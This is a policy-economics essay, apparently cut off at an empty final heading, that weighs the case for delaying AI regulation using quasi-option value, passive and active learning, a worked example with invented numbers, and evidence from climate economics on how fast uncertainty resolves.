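# Active and passive learning about AI risk, and the case for delaying regulation

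## The argument for waiting and the information it relies on

Governments could act now to require artificial intelligence developers to test models before release or to report serious accidents, or they could leave such rules until later. Many who prefer to wait argue that nobody yet knows how dangerous the most capable systems are, and that people will know more before long. Economists have studied this kind of argument since the 1970s, at first for dams and later for climate policy, and they came to ask where the expected knowledge would come from. Some information arrives at the same pace whatever anyone does, but some arrives only if somebody deploys the technology, pays for a study or writes a rule that compels disclosure.

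The debate mostly concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write text, produce software and do many other tasks. People already use these models on a very large scale, and that use continues if a government makes no decision about them.

### The case for delay

The strongest argument for waiting starts from uncertainty about the risks of AI. Specialists disagree about whether some of these risks exist at all, so a rule that lawmakers write now may aim at the wrong thing. It would also be hard to repeal, because firms would have spent money on compliance and agencies would have hired staff to enforce it. Evidence accumulates over time, so a legislature that waits a few years can write a better rule. On this argument, waiting gives up only the protection that a badly aimed rule would have offered.

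Rules on AI can quickly become outdated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives an example. Some governments decide which models to regulate by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

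When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on severe harms from the most capable AI models, in September 2024, he wrote that his approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science".

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain capabilities rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm. The 2025 edition of their report, quoted at length in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), describes the danger of acting early more mildly, saying that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". An entrenched measure does much more harm than an unnecessary one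 that a legislature can drop next year, and the economics of waiting is largely about that difference.

### Quasi-option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the basic result in 1974. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) explains it with the standard example of a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Suppose planners expect the benefits of building now to slightly exceed the costs, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor building. But suppose also that in ten years they will know much better what the valley is worth. They can use that knowledge only if they haven't already flooded the valley. If they wait, they can build the dam if the valley turns out to matter little and keep the valley if it turns out to matter a lot.

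Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when more information is expected. An analysis that leaves it out favours building the dam too much, even for planners who are not averse to risk. Ha-Duong defines it exactly as the value of future information if one preserves, minus the value of the same information if one develops. For a perfectly irreversible dam, the second term is zero because nothing learned later can undo it. Where both options leave some room for correction, both terms are positive and the difference can be positive or negative.

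Quasi-option value is only one part of the value of waiting. A town that postpones its dam also goes without the electricity for ten years. The value of waiting is the gain from deciding later with better information, minus the losses from having no decision in the meantime. It can be negative even when the information is very good.

In the dam example, the loss of the valley and the money spent on the dam are both irreversible, and both are reasons to wait. Ha-Duong points out that in climate policy the irreversibilities conflict. Cutting emissions early requires irreversible investment that may later prove needless, which is a reason to wait, but carrying on as usual adds gases that stay in the atmosphere for generations, which is a reason to act soon.

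AI regulation resembles the climate case in that rules can become hard to remove, while some harms and deployments cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Once released, such a model cannot be recalled. The absence of a rule can also have lasting effects. Bommasani and Singer's group cite the early internet, where initial technical decisions persisted after their risks had become apparent, and conclude that early choices by engineers and policymakers create path dependence.

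Irreversibility is therefore not a reason to wait or to act until someone has compared how hard the rule and the harm would each be to reverse. The answer depends on the particular rule and harm. A licensing system with its own agency is harder to undo than a reporting duty that expires after three years. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives poor advice, but it can't retrieve copies of a dangerous model.

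### Delaying a rule is different from delaying a technology

In the dam story, the planners who wait postpone the irreversible project itself, so the valley they might want to save stays as it is while they learn.

When a government postpones an AI rule, developers go on training and releasing models, and customers go on building them into their work. The closest equivalent to postponing the dam would be postponing the models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses that kind of delay, a pause in AI development whose benefit depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a proposal that would delay regulation instead. Under the draft, from US representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, federal law would override state AI laws for three years. The override would not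 itself slow the release of any model.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) helps distinguish what society can learn from delaying a technology and from delaying its regulation. In its model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology over time and cannot scale back down. Society can learn "by doing", as the technology spreads, or "by waiting", as time passes with the scale held fixed. Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous that cannot be withdrawn, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Pausing the technology means learning by waiting. Pausing rules normally allows both kinds of learning at once, but with more exposure to the technology. People who defend a pause on rules with the intuition behind the dam, that it is prudent to hold still until one knows more, are therefore using an argument for pausing the technology, which they do not propose.

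A better argument for delay is that a rule may itself be hard to reverse, so postponing it keeps the choice of rule open. This argument is sound but incomplete without an estimate of what happens outside the legislature while lawmakers wait.

### Passive learning, active learning and experimentation

Economists use "learning" here to mean moving from a prior, the probability one gives a claim before seeing some evidence, to a posterior, the probability one gives it afterwards. The best time to regulate depends on how fast the evidence arrives and what controls that rate.

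Passive (exogenous) learning draws on information that arrives at the same rate regardless of what anyone deploys, regulates or funds. Active (endogenous) learning draws on information that arrives faster or slower depending on those choices. One form is learning from deployment, where the evidence appears only because systems are in real use. Another is experimentation, where a decision-maker chooses an action partly for what it will reveal, and may accept a worse result now to make a better decision later.

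The literature uses these terms differently. In *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, Hwang, Tol and Hofkes call learning "passive" when it is a by-product of emissions policy. In such models, a planner sets a carbon tax, the tax affects the temperature, and the temperature record gradually reveals how sensitive the climate is. The planner influences what there is to observe but does not set out to learn. They reserve "active" for funded research, such as a denser network of weather stations.

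| How the information arrives | Term | Term in Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At a rate that no decision affects | Passive learning | Exogenous learning |
| As a by-product of emissions or deployment | Active learning (for AI, learning from deployment) | Passive learning |
| Through a policy chosen partly for what it will reveal | Active learning (experimentation) | Experimentation |
| Through paid research | Active learning | Active learning |

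The second row is easy to misclassify. A regulator who watches complaints accumulate as chatbots spread is learning actively, because slower deployment would have produced fewer complaints to study. The regulator may still feel like a passive observer, and Hwang and colleagues would also use the word "passive".

### Where evidence on AI risk could come from

Some evidence comes from research that would continue under any policy, such as theoretical work, historical comparison and laboratory studies of how models behave. This is the closest the field has to passive learning, but it still depends partly on what developers release, because outside researchers need models to study. Bengio and colleagues note that releases of open-weight models may let more of these researchers examine highly capable systems. Testing before release is a second source, which depends on what developers choose to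 test and whom they allow to take part. Deployment provides a third kind of evidence, from accidents, misuse and ordinary use.

Regulation can also produce evidence. A law can protect employees who disclose problems or require developers to report incidents. A regulatory sandbox, which lets selected firms operate temporarily under special rules and supervision, can show how a rule works before it applies to everyone. When neighbouring jurisdictions adopt different rules, researchers may get a natural experiment, a difference they did not arrange but can use to estimate the rules' effects.

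The argument for delay depends on where the evidence comes from. If the evidence is passive, a legislature that adopts a rule today will receive the same evidence as one that waits, and can amend the rule when the evidence arrives. The only advantage of delay is then that it avoids a mistake that is hard to undo.

If the evidence comes from deployment, a rule that restricts deployment also restricts learning, and the case for delaying regulation is stronger. Fisher and Michael Hanemann argued in 1987, in a passage that Ha-Duong quotes, that the case for "some development" grows when one can learn the consequences of an irreversible development only by undertaking it. The word "some" matters because a limited release might provide most of the evidence that a full one would. Ha-Duong adds a second qualification from climate policy, where emissions controls are likely to bring scientific and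 institutional learning of their own, so the net effect is ambiguous.

If developers hold the relevant facts and disclose them only when the law requires it, a government that waits for evidence before imposing any duty may wait indefinitely.

### Who holds which position

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Others who favour waiting take less strict positions. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote in the same year that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence where policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for lighter measures immediately. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for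 the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light-touch legislation over heavier rules.

A second group would act before the evidence is complete. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a practical reason: in complex systems, decisive information may appear only after intervention has become costlier or less effective. If a harm spreads exponentially, acting late can cost orders of magnitude more than acting early. This argument depends on how the harm spreads, and people often dispute whether a given AI risk would spread exponentially. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a legal reason. It examines the precautionary principle in international law, which could in theory require regulation even where scientists disagree about whether a threat exists, and it counts human extinction from AI among such threats.

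Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, hold a third view, that governments should regulate first to obtain evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but that it is also a reason to require disclosure. They also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to examine who is asking for delay, but it cannot show whether evidence on AI is coming.

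The camps overlap. Bommasani, who signed the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, was also a lead writer of the California report. That report recommends several kinds of policy for generating evidence, and it counts modelling and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harm. Someone can consistently support disclosure rules now and a long wait before any ban. The harder disagreement is over substantive limits, and it depends on whether evidence will arrive before the harm becomes permanent.

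### Why international rules sharpen the question

Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. A binding international agreement also requires governments with different priorities to negotiate, and amending it usually means negotiating again. An early mistake in a treaty would therefore last longer than one in a national statute, which strengthens the case for waiting. But the slow process also weakens that case, because if governments open talks only when the evidence is conclusive, AI systems will be deployed for several more years before the protection arrives.

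In a 1996 passage that Ha-Duong quotes, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change advised governments to choose a prudent strategy and adjust it as information came in. That advice assumes the strategy can be adjusted. Negotiators on AI could try to make adjustment possible, for instance by fixing reporting duties in the treaty itself and leaving technical thresholds to an annex that a smaller body can revise.

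International coordination also limits what regulators can learn. Bengio and colleagues list reduced regulatory experimentation among its drawbacks. When every country applies the same rule, nobody can compare it with another. But without coordination, firms can move to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, and a harm that begins there can cross borders before anyone has learned much from comparing the rules.

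## What a delayed rule is worth under each source of evidence

Suppose a legislature can adopt a rule on AI either now or a few years from now. This section's example uses invented numbers. It keeps the risk, the harm and the cost of the rule fixed, and changes only the source of the evidence and what the legislature can do with it.

### The set-up

The legislature makes a decision at the start of each of two periods. The chance that AI is harmful is 0.25. If it is, it does 10 units of harm in every period without a rule. The rule prevents all of this harm and costs 2 units a period, whether or not AI is harmful. There is no discounting, so a cost counts the same in either period. In most of the cases, the legislature has a 0.8 chance of finding out whether AI is harmful before period two.

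On present evidence, the rule is narrowly worth having. The expected harm without it is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 a period, while the rule costs 2. Never regulating would therefore lead to an expected harm of 5.0 over the two periods.

If the legislature learns the truth by period two, it will use the rule only if AI is harmful, at an expected cost of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If it still doesn't know, it will use the rule anyway, at a cost of 2, because the expected harm without it is 2.5. With a 0.8 chance of knowing, the expected cost in period two is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 2 if there is no chance of knowing. The prospect of evidence is worth the difference, 1.2, but only if the legislature is still free to act on what it learns.

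| Choice for period one | Evidence before period two | Cost in period one | Cost in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | Makes no difference | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Wait | Arrives anyway (0.8) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Repealable rule | Arrives anyway (0.8) | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Repealable rule that stops deployment | None, because only deployment produces it | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Wait | None, because only regulation produces it | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
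| Pilot rule on half the market | Pilot produces it (0.8) | 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 | 0.8 | 3.05 |
| Wait | Regulator sees little of it (0.2) | 2.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Wait, with a reporting duty | Regulator sees it (0.8) | 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

### Evidence that arrives anyway

If the only available rule is permanent, waiting is better by 0.7. The legislature gives up 0.5 in the first period, since the expected harm is 2.5 and the rule would have cost 2. It gains 1.2, the quasi-option value, from a better decision in the second period.

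*Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin 2008) gives a similar example from law. An existing policy yields 50 a period. A new policy costs 20 to introduce and then yields either 120 a period, with probability 0.6, or nothing. The new policy is better on average, but lawmakers who adopt it cannot reverse it. At a 10 percent discount rate, adopting it immediately is worth 700, while waiting one period to find out whether it works is worth about 874. This result depends on the policy being irreversible and on lawmakers learning its value even if nobody tries it.

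If the legislature can repeal the rule, it can decide each period on the evidence available at the time, and waiting loses its advantage. Regulating now costs 2 instead of 2.5 in the first period and leaves the second period's cost at 0.8, for a total of 2.8, which is 0.5 less than waiting. Waiting would be better only if the chance of harm were below 0.2, and then the rule would not be worth its cost on present evidence, whatever the legislature expected to learn.

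Repeal is rarely this easy. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare a law to an investment because lawmakers cannot recover what they spent on adopting it if it turns out to be bad. Suppose the rule in the example also has a one-off start-up cost. A legislature that acts now is certain to pay it, while one that waits pays only if it learns that AI is harmful (probability 0.2) or learns nothing (also 0.2). Waiting therefore saves 60 percent of the start-up cost on average. If that cost exceeds about 0.83, the saving is larger than the 0.5 lost by waiting, so delay is better even though the rule can be repealed.

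Politics can also keep a needless rule in place. Scott Wallsten argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* (2026) that a new programme creates organised groups with a stake in it faster than it creates evidence. His main case is a US scheme for sharing radio spectrum between government and commercial users, which regulators called an experiment. More than a decade after it began, the parties still disagree about how to measure its success. Wallsten accepts that some experiments end, such as a small pilot that nobody relies on and that has an expiry date in law.

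Adopting the rule now is better than waiting if the legislature would have more than about a 58 percent chance of repealing it after learning that it is needless. With a 50 percent chance, the expected total from adopting is 3.4, slightly worse than waiting. Lawmakers can raise the chance of repeal with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. Listokin recommends such clauses for keeping policies reversible.

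### Evidence that only deployment produces

If only deployment produces evidence, a legislature that stops deployment learns nothing before period two. It keeps the rule, since a loss of 2 is still less than a loss of 2.5, and its total loss is 4.0. The power to repeal is worth nothing because the legislature will never get evidence that justifies using it. Waiting is clearly better, with a total loss of 3.3, and this is the strongest case for delay in the example.

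Published models of AI adoption make different assumptions about how society learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) has society learn as time passes, while *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes learning depend on adoption itself. Theory cannot settle which assumption is right, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat the question as empirical. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site holds oil, but biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without anyone clearing its habitat. They thought the second kind of research was often more relevant to environmental harm. Testers can examine in a laboratory whether an AI model gives dangerous instructions, but it is much harder to learn there how people's habits will change after years of using one.

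Most proposed rules would slow deployment or change its form without stopping it, so the legislature would lose only part of the evidence. Suppose a repealable rule cuts the chance of learning the truth from 0.8 to 0.5. The expected cost in period two is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, and the total is 3.25, still slightly better than waiting. If the rule cuts the chance to 0.4, the total is 3.4 and waiting is better. Opponents of a rule therefore have to show that it would reduce learning by a large amount, not just that it would reduce it.

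Health agencies face a related choice when they assess a new treatment. As *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* explains, an agency can approve the treatment while researchers collect more data, or wait for the data before deciding. Waiting may be the only option if approval would be hard to reverse or would make further data harder to collect. With AI, by contrast, it is restriction that can make data harder to collect.

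### A pilot rule on half the market

A legislature can also regulate only part of the market. A pilot rule covering half the market costs 1 in the first period, and the expected harm in the other half is 1.25. If the pilot reveals the truth with probability 0.8, the total is 3.05. This is less than the total for waiting, because the pilot protects half the market without losing any evidence.

That last assumption is demanding. If only deployment produces evidence, and halving unrestricted deployment also halves the chance of learning the truth, that chance falls to 0.4. The cost of period two is then 1.4 and the total rises to 3.65, which is worse than waiting. The pilot is better than waiting only if its chance of revealing the truth is above 0.63.

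Whether half the market is enough depends on the kind of harm. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the policy conclusion depends on how quickly the returns from further development diminish. A few exploratory wells may show whether there is oil. Similarly, a small release will reveal a fault that affects one user in a thousand, but may not reveal one that affects one in ten million.

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, study a planner who can learn both passively and actively. The planner may learn the truth from outside information, and developing a larger share of a natural area raises the chance of learning it. They call the extra benefit of learning through development the "testing value". It often leads the planner to develop only part of the area, whereas a planner who can learn only from outside information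 develops all of it or none. Partial development makes sense because cleared land cannot be restored, so clearing more of it makes the planner more likely to learn the truth but leaves less land that could still be saved.

Regulators could limit deployment in other ways, such as the cap Koh and Sanguanmoo propose on how fast a firm can scale up. The cap tightens or loosens as information arrives, so it leaves room to learn from deployment without letting a firm reach full scale immediately.

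A pilot may also show how well the rule works, which nobody can observe while waiting. The example leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the rule prevents all harm. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, argue that field experiments should be one of an agency's standard tools for weighing costs and benefits. They also find that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too reluctant to let them.

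### Evidence that needs a rule, or that regulators never see

Waiting is worst when nobody learns anything without regulation. The legislature bears an expected harm of 2.5 in the first period and then adopts the rule it could have adopted at the start. The total is 4.5, which is worse than under even a permanent rule.

Developers may sometimes have reasons not to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against describing dangers in internal documents, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court. Unless developers have a duty to keep records, some of the evidence that a legislature is waiting for may never exist.

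In other cases the developer has evidence that the regulator may not see. Suppose that developers learn the truth from deployment with probability 0.8, but the regulator learns it with probability only 0.2. The cost of waiting then rises from 3.3 to 4.2, slightly above the cost of a permanent rule, because the regulator learns less even though society as a whole learns as much as before.

A reporting duty that costs 0.1 and restores the regulator's chance to 0.8 reduces the total to 3.4. The duty saves 0.9 in expected costs, so it would be worth adopting at any cost up to 0.9. The legislature can adopt it and still postpone the main rule. If the legislature can repeal the main rule, and that rule does not interfere with learning, adopting both now lowers the total further, to 2.9.

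The duty's light burden is an assumption, and developers might dispute it. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is generally much less burdensome than limits on what a developer may do, and that leading developers have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding measures. They also answer the objection that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation, arguing that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers it was needed. That is a good answer to people who say they are waiting for evidence, but it will not reassure a firm that expects lawmakers to misread its reports.

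### Harm that lasts

So far, we have assumed that a rule adopted in period two ends all the harm. Suppose instead that some first-period harm continues into the second period even under the rule. For instance, a stolen model may still be circulating, or people who lost their savings to a fraud may not have recovered them.

The expected first-period harm under waiting is 2.5, so every 10 percent of it that persists adds 0.25 to the total. If none of it persists, waiting is better than the permanent rule by 0.7. That advantage disappears when 28 percent of the harm (0.7 ÷ 2.5) persists. Above that level, the legislature should prefer even a rule it can never correct. The same threshold applies to a rule that stops deployment and all learning with it. If all the harm persists, the total for waiting is 5.8.

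Because the pilot exposes only half the market, it stays cheaper than the permanent rule even when a larger share of the harm persists, up to 76 percent.

Lasting harm is different from severe harm. Listokin notes that an economy may recover from a catastrophic loss, while the extinction of a species is permanent even if many people would not call it a catastrophe. The 10 units in the example already include severity. If the harm also lasts, it adds further harm that no later decision can remove, however good the evidence has become.

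### What the example leaves out

The legislature in the example either learns the truth or learns nothing, but real evidence can mislead. In Gans's model only harm produces a signal, so a quiet period is reassuring but not conclusive. Suppose harmful AI causes a visible accident in the first period with probability 0.8 and harmless AI never does. After a period without accidents, the chance that AI is harmful falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent, and a legislature that waited will not regulate. Because this is occasionally a mistake, the expected loss from waiting rises from 3.3 to 3.4. If harmless AI also causes a false alarm with probability 0.2, the expected loss is 3.7.

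Weak signals can be worth nothing. If harmful AI causes a visible accident with a probability of only 0.2, and there are no false alarms, a period without an accident lowers the estimated chance of harm to 21 percent. The rule is still worth adopting at that level, so the legislature regulates whether or not it sees an accident. Waiting therefore causes a loss of 4.5, the same as with no evidence.

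The example also leaves out lobbying. It assumes that a legislature that waits will adopt the rule whenever the rule is worth having. But by then firms may have built large businesses that the rule would threaten. If the chance that they block it is more than 41 percent, waiting is worse than the permanent rule. Firms can also influence what regulators believe. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies come to control an agency's decisions by submitting large amounts of difficult material.

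The costs are also too uniform. A rule that stops deployment would normally cost far more than one that requires testing, because it would deprive people of the benefits of AI, yet both cost 2 in the example. If the rule cost more than 2.5, the legislature would not adopt it on present evidence.

The results also depend on the initial chance of harm. The 25 percent assumed here is close to the point where having the rule is only as good as having no rule. Above 31 percent, the permanent rule would be better than waiting, even if evidence would arrive anyway. Two people who agree about where the evidence will come from can therefore still disagree about delay if one thinks harm is more likely.

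### The quantities that decide the matter

Economists have drawn up such lists for lawmaking in general. Fagan and Khan summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and co-authors in which lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that they cannot recover the cost of making it, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing, and its short-term benefits are small. None of these conditions concerns the rule's own effect on the evidence, or who gets to see it. For a given chance of harm and given costs, the example points to five quantities:

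- How much the legislature would learn by waiting. Waiting beats a permanent rule only if the chance of learning the truth is above one in three.
- Whether the rule stops the learning. Waiting beats a freely repealable rule only if the rule would lower that chance by more than 33 percentage points.
- Who sees the result. Evidence that stays with developers does not improve the legislature's decision.
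- Whether the legislature can repeal the rule, both legally and politically, once the evidence shows that it is needless.
- How much of the harm lasts after a rule is in place.

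## What climate economics found about learning and waiting

Since the early 1990s, climate economists have studied much the same problem that the legislature faced in the previous section. A government can pay to cut greenhouse gas emissions now, or it can let them continue until it knows more about how strongly the climate will respond. In the early models, the government learned the answer on a fixed date whatever it did, which is purely passive learning. Later models let the government learn from the temperature record, which depends on past emissions, and a few let it experiment or buy better instruments.

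### Why expected learning can favour either choice

In the dam story, the prospect of better information is a reason to hold back. For the climate, it does not necessarily mean that a government that expects to learn should cut emissions more today than one that does not. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed this in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, after some economists had concluded that the reasoning in the dam story must also apply to the climate. Even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the conditions, published by Epstein in 1980, that theorists had used to tell when the prospect of learning is a reason to hold back.

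The difficulty is the conflict between irreversibilities that Ha-Duong described. A government that expects to learn may want to emit less today, but it may also want to invest less in pollution-control equipment, as Kolstad points out in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996). Which motive is stronger depends on the numbers. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one, because firms can respond to a temporary tax by burning less fuel, without building anything they might later regret.

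A later article, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), partly restores the original view. It finds that the case for extra caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

Webster (2002), in *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy*, argues that future learning should affect today's decision only if today's action changes future marginal costs or marginal damages, meaning the cost of cutting one more tonne later or the harm that one more tonne would then do. Suppose that a tonne emitted in 2050 does the same harm, and costs the same to avoid, however much people emit now. The government can then base today's policy on what it knows today and choose again in 2050. It may learn a great deal in between, but today's policy would not make that knowledge more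 or less useful.

The legislature in the previous section was in this position when it could repeal its rule freely and no harm lasted. But Webster's condition takes the learning as given, so it does not cover a rule that changes the evidence.

When Webster ran a mid-sized model of the climate and the economy, the best emissions limit for today was the same whether or not the uncertainty would be resolved before the next decision. This is only weak evidence that learning is unimportant, because the model had very few links between periods. Webster says that most climate-economy models lack such links, and learning had a larger effect in a simple example with stronger ones.

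### How fast the temperature record reveals the answer

Most studies of the speed of learning concern climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Each year's global temperature provides new evidence about it. This is technically active learning, because emissions affect the temperature, but it is close to passive, because one year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide that has built up over centuries. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, compared a year in which the world eliminates all its emissions with a year in which it cuts none. The remaining uncertainty about the climate's response differed by less than a hundredth of one percent between the two.

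Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, modelled a planner who does not know how strongly greenhouse gases warm the air. The planner starts with a prior and updates it each year using new temperature data. Random weather obscures the signal, since an unusually warm year may reflect either a sensitive climate or chance. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, estimated that this planner needed about 90 years to learn the strength of the warming effect.

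A second unknown can make learning take far longer. *The Climate Change Learning Curve* (Leach 2007) adds uncertainty about how long a temperature shock persists. A run of warm decades could then come from carbon or from a chance shock that is fading slowly, and the same record fits both. Leach finds that learning may take thousands of years. In this model, the best policy depends on the planner's best guess but not on how uncertain that guess is.

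However, a government may not need a precise answer. Kelly and Tan distinguish learning the true value from ruling out the worst values. In their model, this year's temperature equals a fraction of last year's, plus the warming effect of greenhouse gases and a random weather shock. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is a constant divided by one minus that fraction. A fraction of 0.65 gives warming of 2.76°C, while 0.81 gives about 5°C and 0.85 about 6.5°C. Ordinary uncertainty about the fraction therefore produces a "fat tail", a chance of extreme warming that shrinks only slowly at higher temperatures.

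The table follows their planner from 2005, assuming the true value is 2.76°C. The last two columns give emissions relative to what a planner who already knew that value would choose.

| Year | Chance that sensitivity is 4.26°C or more | 95% range for sensitivity | Emissions if the planner learns | Emissions if the planner cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16.5% | 0.97 to 7.09°C | 19% lower | 38% lower |
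| 2010 | 1.3% | 2.07 to 3.57°C | 8% lower | 46% lower |
| 2015 | 0.02% | 2.39 to 3.30°C | 4% lower | 48% lower |
| 2020 | Under 0.0001% | 2.51 to 3.19°C | 1% lower | 48% lower |

The extra cut insures against extreme warming. The prospect of learning halves it in the first year, because the planner knows that the extremes will soon either be ruled out or become more credible, while there is still time to respond. Averaged over all the values the planner thinks possible, rejecting the extremes takes about 9 years at 99 percent confidence and about 15 years at 99.9 percent. Learning the true value to within 5 percent takes around 80 years, but by then the remaining uncertainty hardly affects policy.

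The planner can rule out extreme values of climate sensitivity early because even ordinary years provide evidence against them. A very sensitive climate would already be warming faster, so the planner can learn that sensitivity is not very high without waiting for a catastrophe. The planner does worse if sensitivity is high. With a true value of 5°C, it takes about 16 years to rule out values above 6.5°C and more than a century to learn the true value. In the meantime, the planner emits too much and must then keep emissions slightly lower for centuries to compensate.

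That correction is possible because the model has no tipping points or other irreversible damage. Kelly and Tan acknowledge that learning would reduce the insurance by less if some damage were irreversible, since the planner might be unable to repair an early mistake. The result also depends on how much the planner cares about the future. With an annual discount rate of 3 percent instead of 5, learning removes about a quarter of the insurance instead of half.

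### What the record has taught so far

By 2015, Kelly and Tan's planner would have all but ruled out a sensitivity above 4.26°C. Real scientists have not been able to do so from the temperature record. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, report that the likely range has not narrowed significantly since the 1970s. Past warming is good evidence against very low values but weak evidence against high ones. One reason is that aerosols, fine particles that often come from the same fuels as carbon dioxide, cool the planet by an uncertain amount and so hide part of the warming. Kelly and Tan's model avoids this problem by assuming that the planner knows exactly how much extra heat greenhouse gases trap.

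Bauer and colleagues ask whether the coming decades will be more informative. They use a simple climate model to generate artificial temperature and ocean-heat records for this century, then try to recover the climate sensitivity they had put in. Unlike earlier researchers, they treat every physical parameter in the model as unknown. If the true sensitivity is 3°C, observations from 2020 to 2050 narrow the range of plausible values by 42 percent.

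If the true climate sensitivity is low, observers know it fairly well by 2100, to within a range about 1.2°C wide. If it is about 5°C, the range in 2100 is still 2.9°C wide and the central estimate is off by 16 percent. High sensitivity is harder to learn because the deep ocean takes around 200 years to adjust, while the air and upper ocean take about ten. In a highly sensitive climate, more than half of the eventual warming comes from the slow adjustment, so little of that part shows up in this century's temperature records. These estimates are probably optimistic, since the researchers analyse the artificial records with the same model that produced them.

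An earlier study, *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, found a similar pattern. Observers could tell a sensitivity of 1.5°C from 3°C by 2030, but could not tell 4.5°C from 6°C until 2065. A government that waits for evidence will therefore be reassured fairly soon if the danger is small and stay uncertain for longest if it is large, so continued uncertainty is weak evidence that the danger is large.

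Observers do learn the short-run response to carbon dioxide well, whatever the long-run sensitivity. By 2100, the central estimate in Bauer and colleagues' experiments is within 1.5 percent of the true value in every case. Evidence can therefore arrive in time to guide policy on warming over the next few decades but too late to guide policy on total eventual warming.

Even if we knew how much the planet will warm, we might not know how much damage the warming will do. Gerlagh and Liski (2014), in *Carbon Prices for the Next Hundred Years*, suggest that another 50 to 100 years may pass without hard evidence on the ultimate economic consequences of current emissions. In their model, each year without damage makes the planner a little more optimistic. If the planner starts out 50 percent sure that warming is harmful, and harmful warming has a 1 percent chance each year of starting to cause visible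 damage, then after 50 years without any damage the planner is still 38 percent sure. The paper finds that the carbon price should keep rising during such a period, because a growing economy has more to lose.

### Emitting more in order to learn

A government that finds this too slow could learn faster by allowing larger emissions, because greater warming is easier to distinguish from normal variation in the weather. In Kelly and Tan's model, the information in one year's temperature grows with the square of the warming so far, so a year at 2°C of warming gives four times as much information as a year at 1°C. Kelly and Kolstad proved that stricter climate policy slows learning for this reason.

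Cutting emissions slows learning about climate sensitivity, much as regulation is said to block learning from deployment, but the effect is tiny. Kelly and Tan's more patient planner, who uses a 3 percent discount rate, cuts emissions much more deeply than the less patient one. After five years, the more patient planner gives extreme sensitivity a 1.4 percent chance, compared with 1.3 percent for the other. Emitting more to learn faster would also reveal high sensitivity only after the gas was in the atmosphere, where it would remain.

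### Cutting emissions in order to learn

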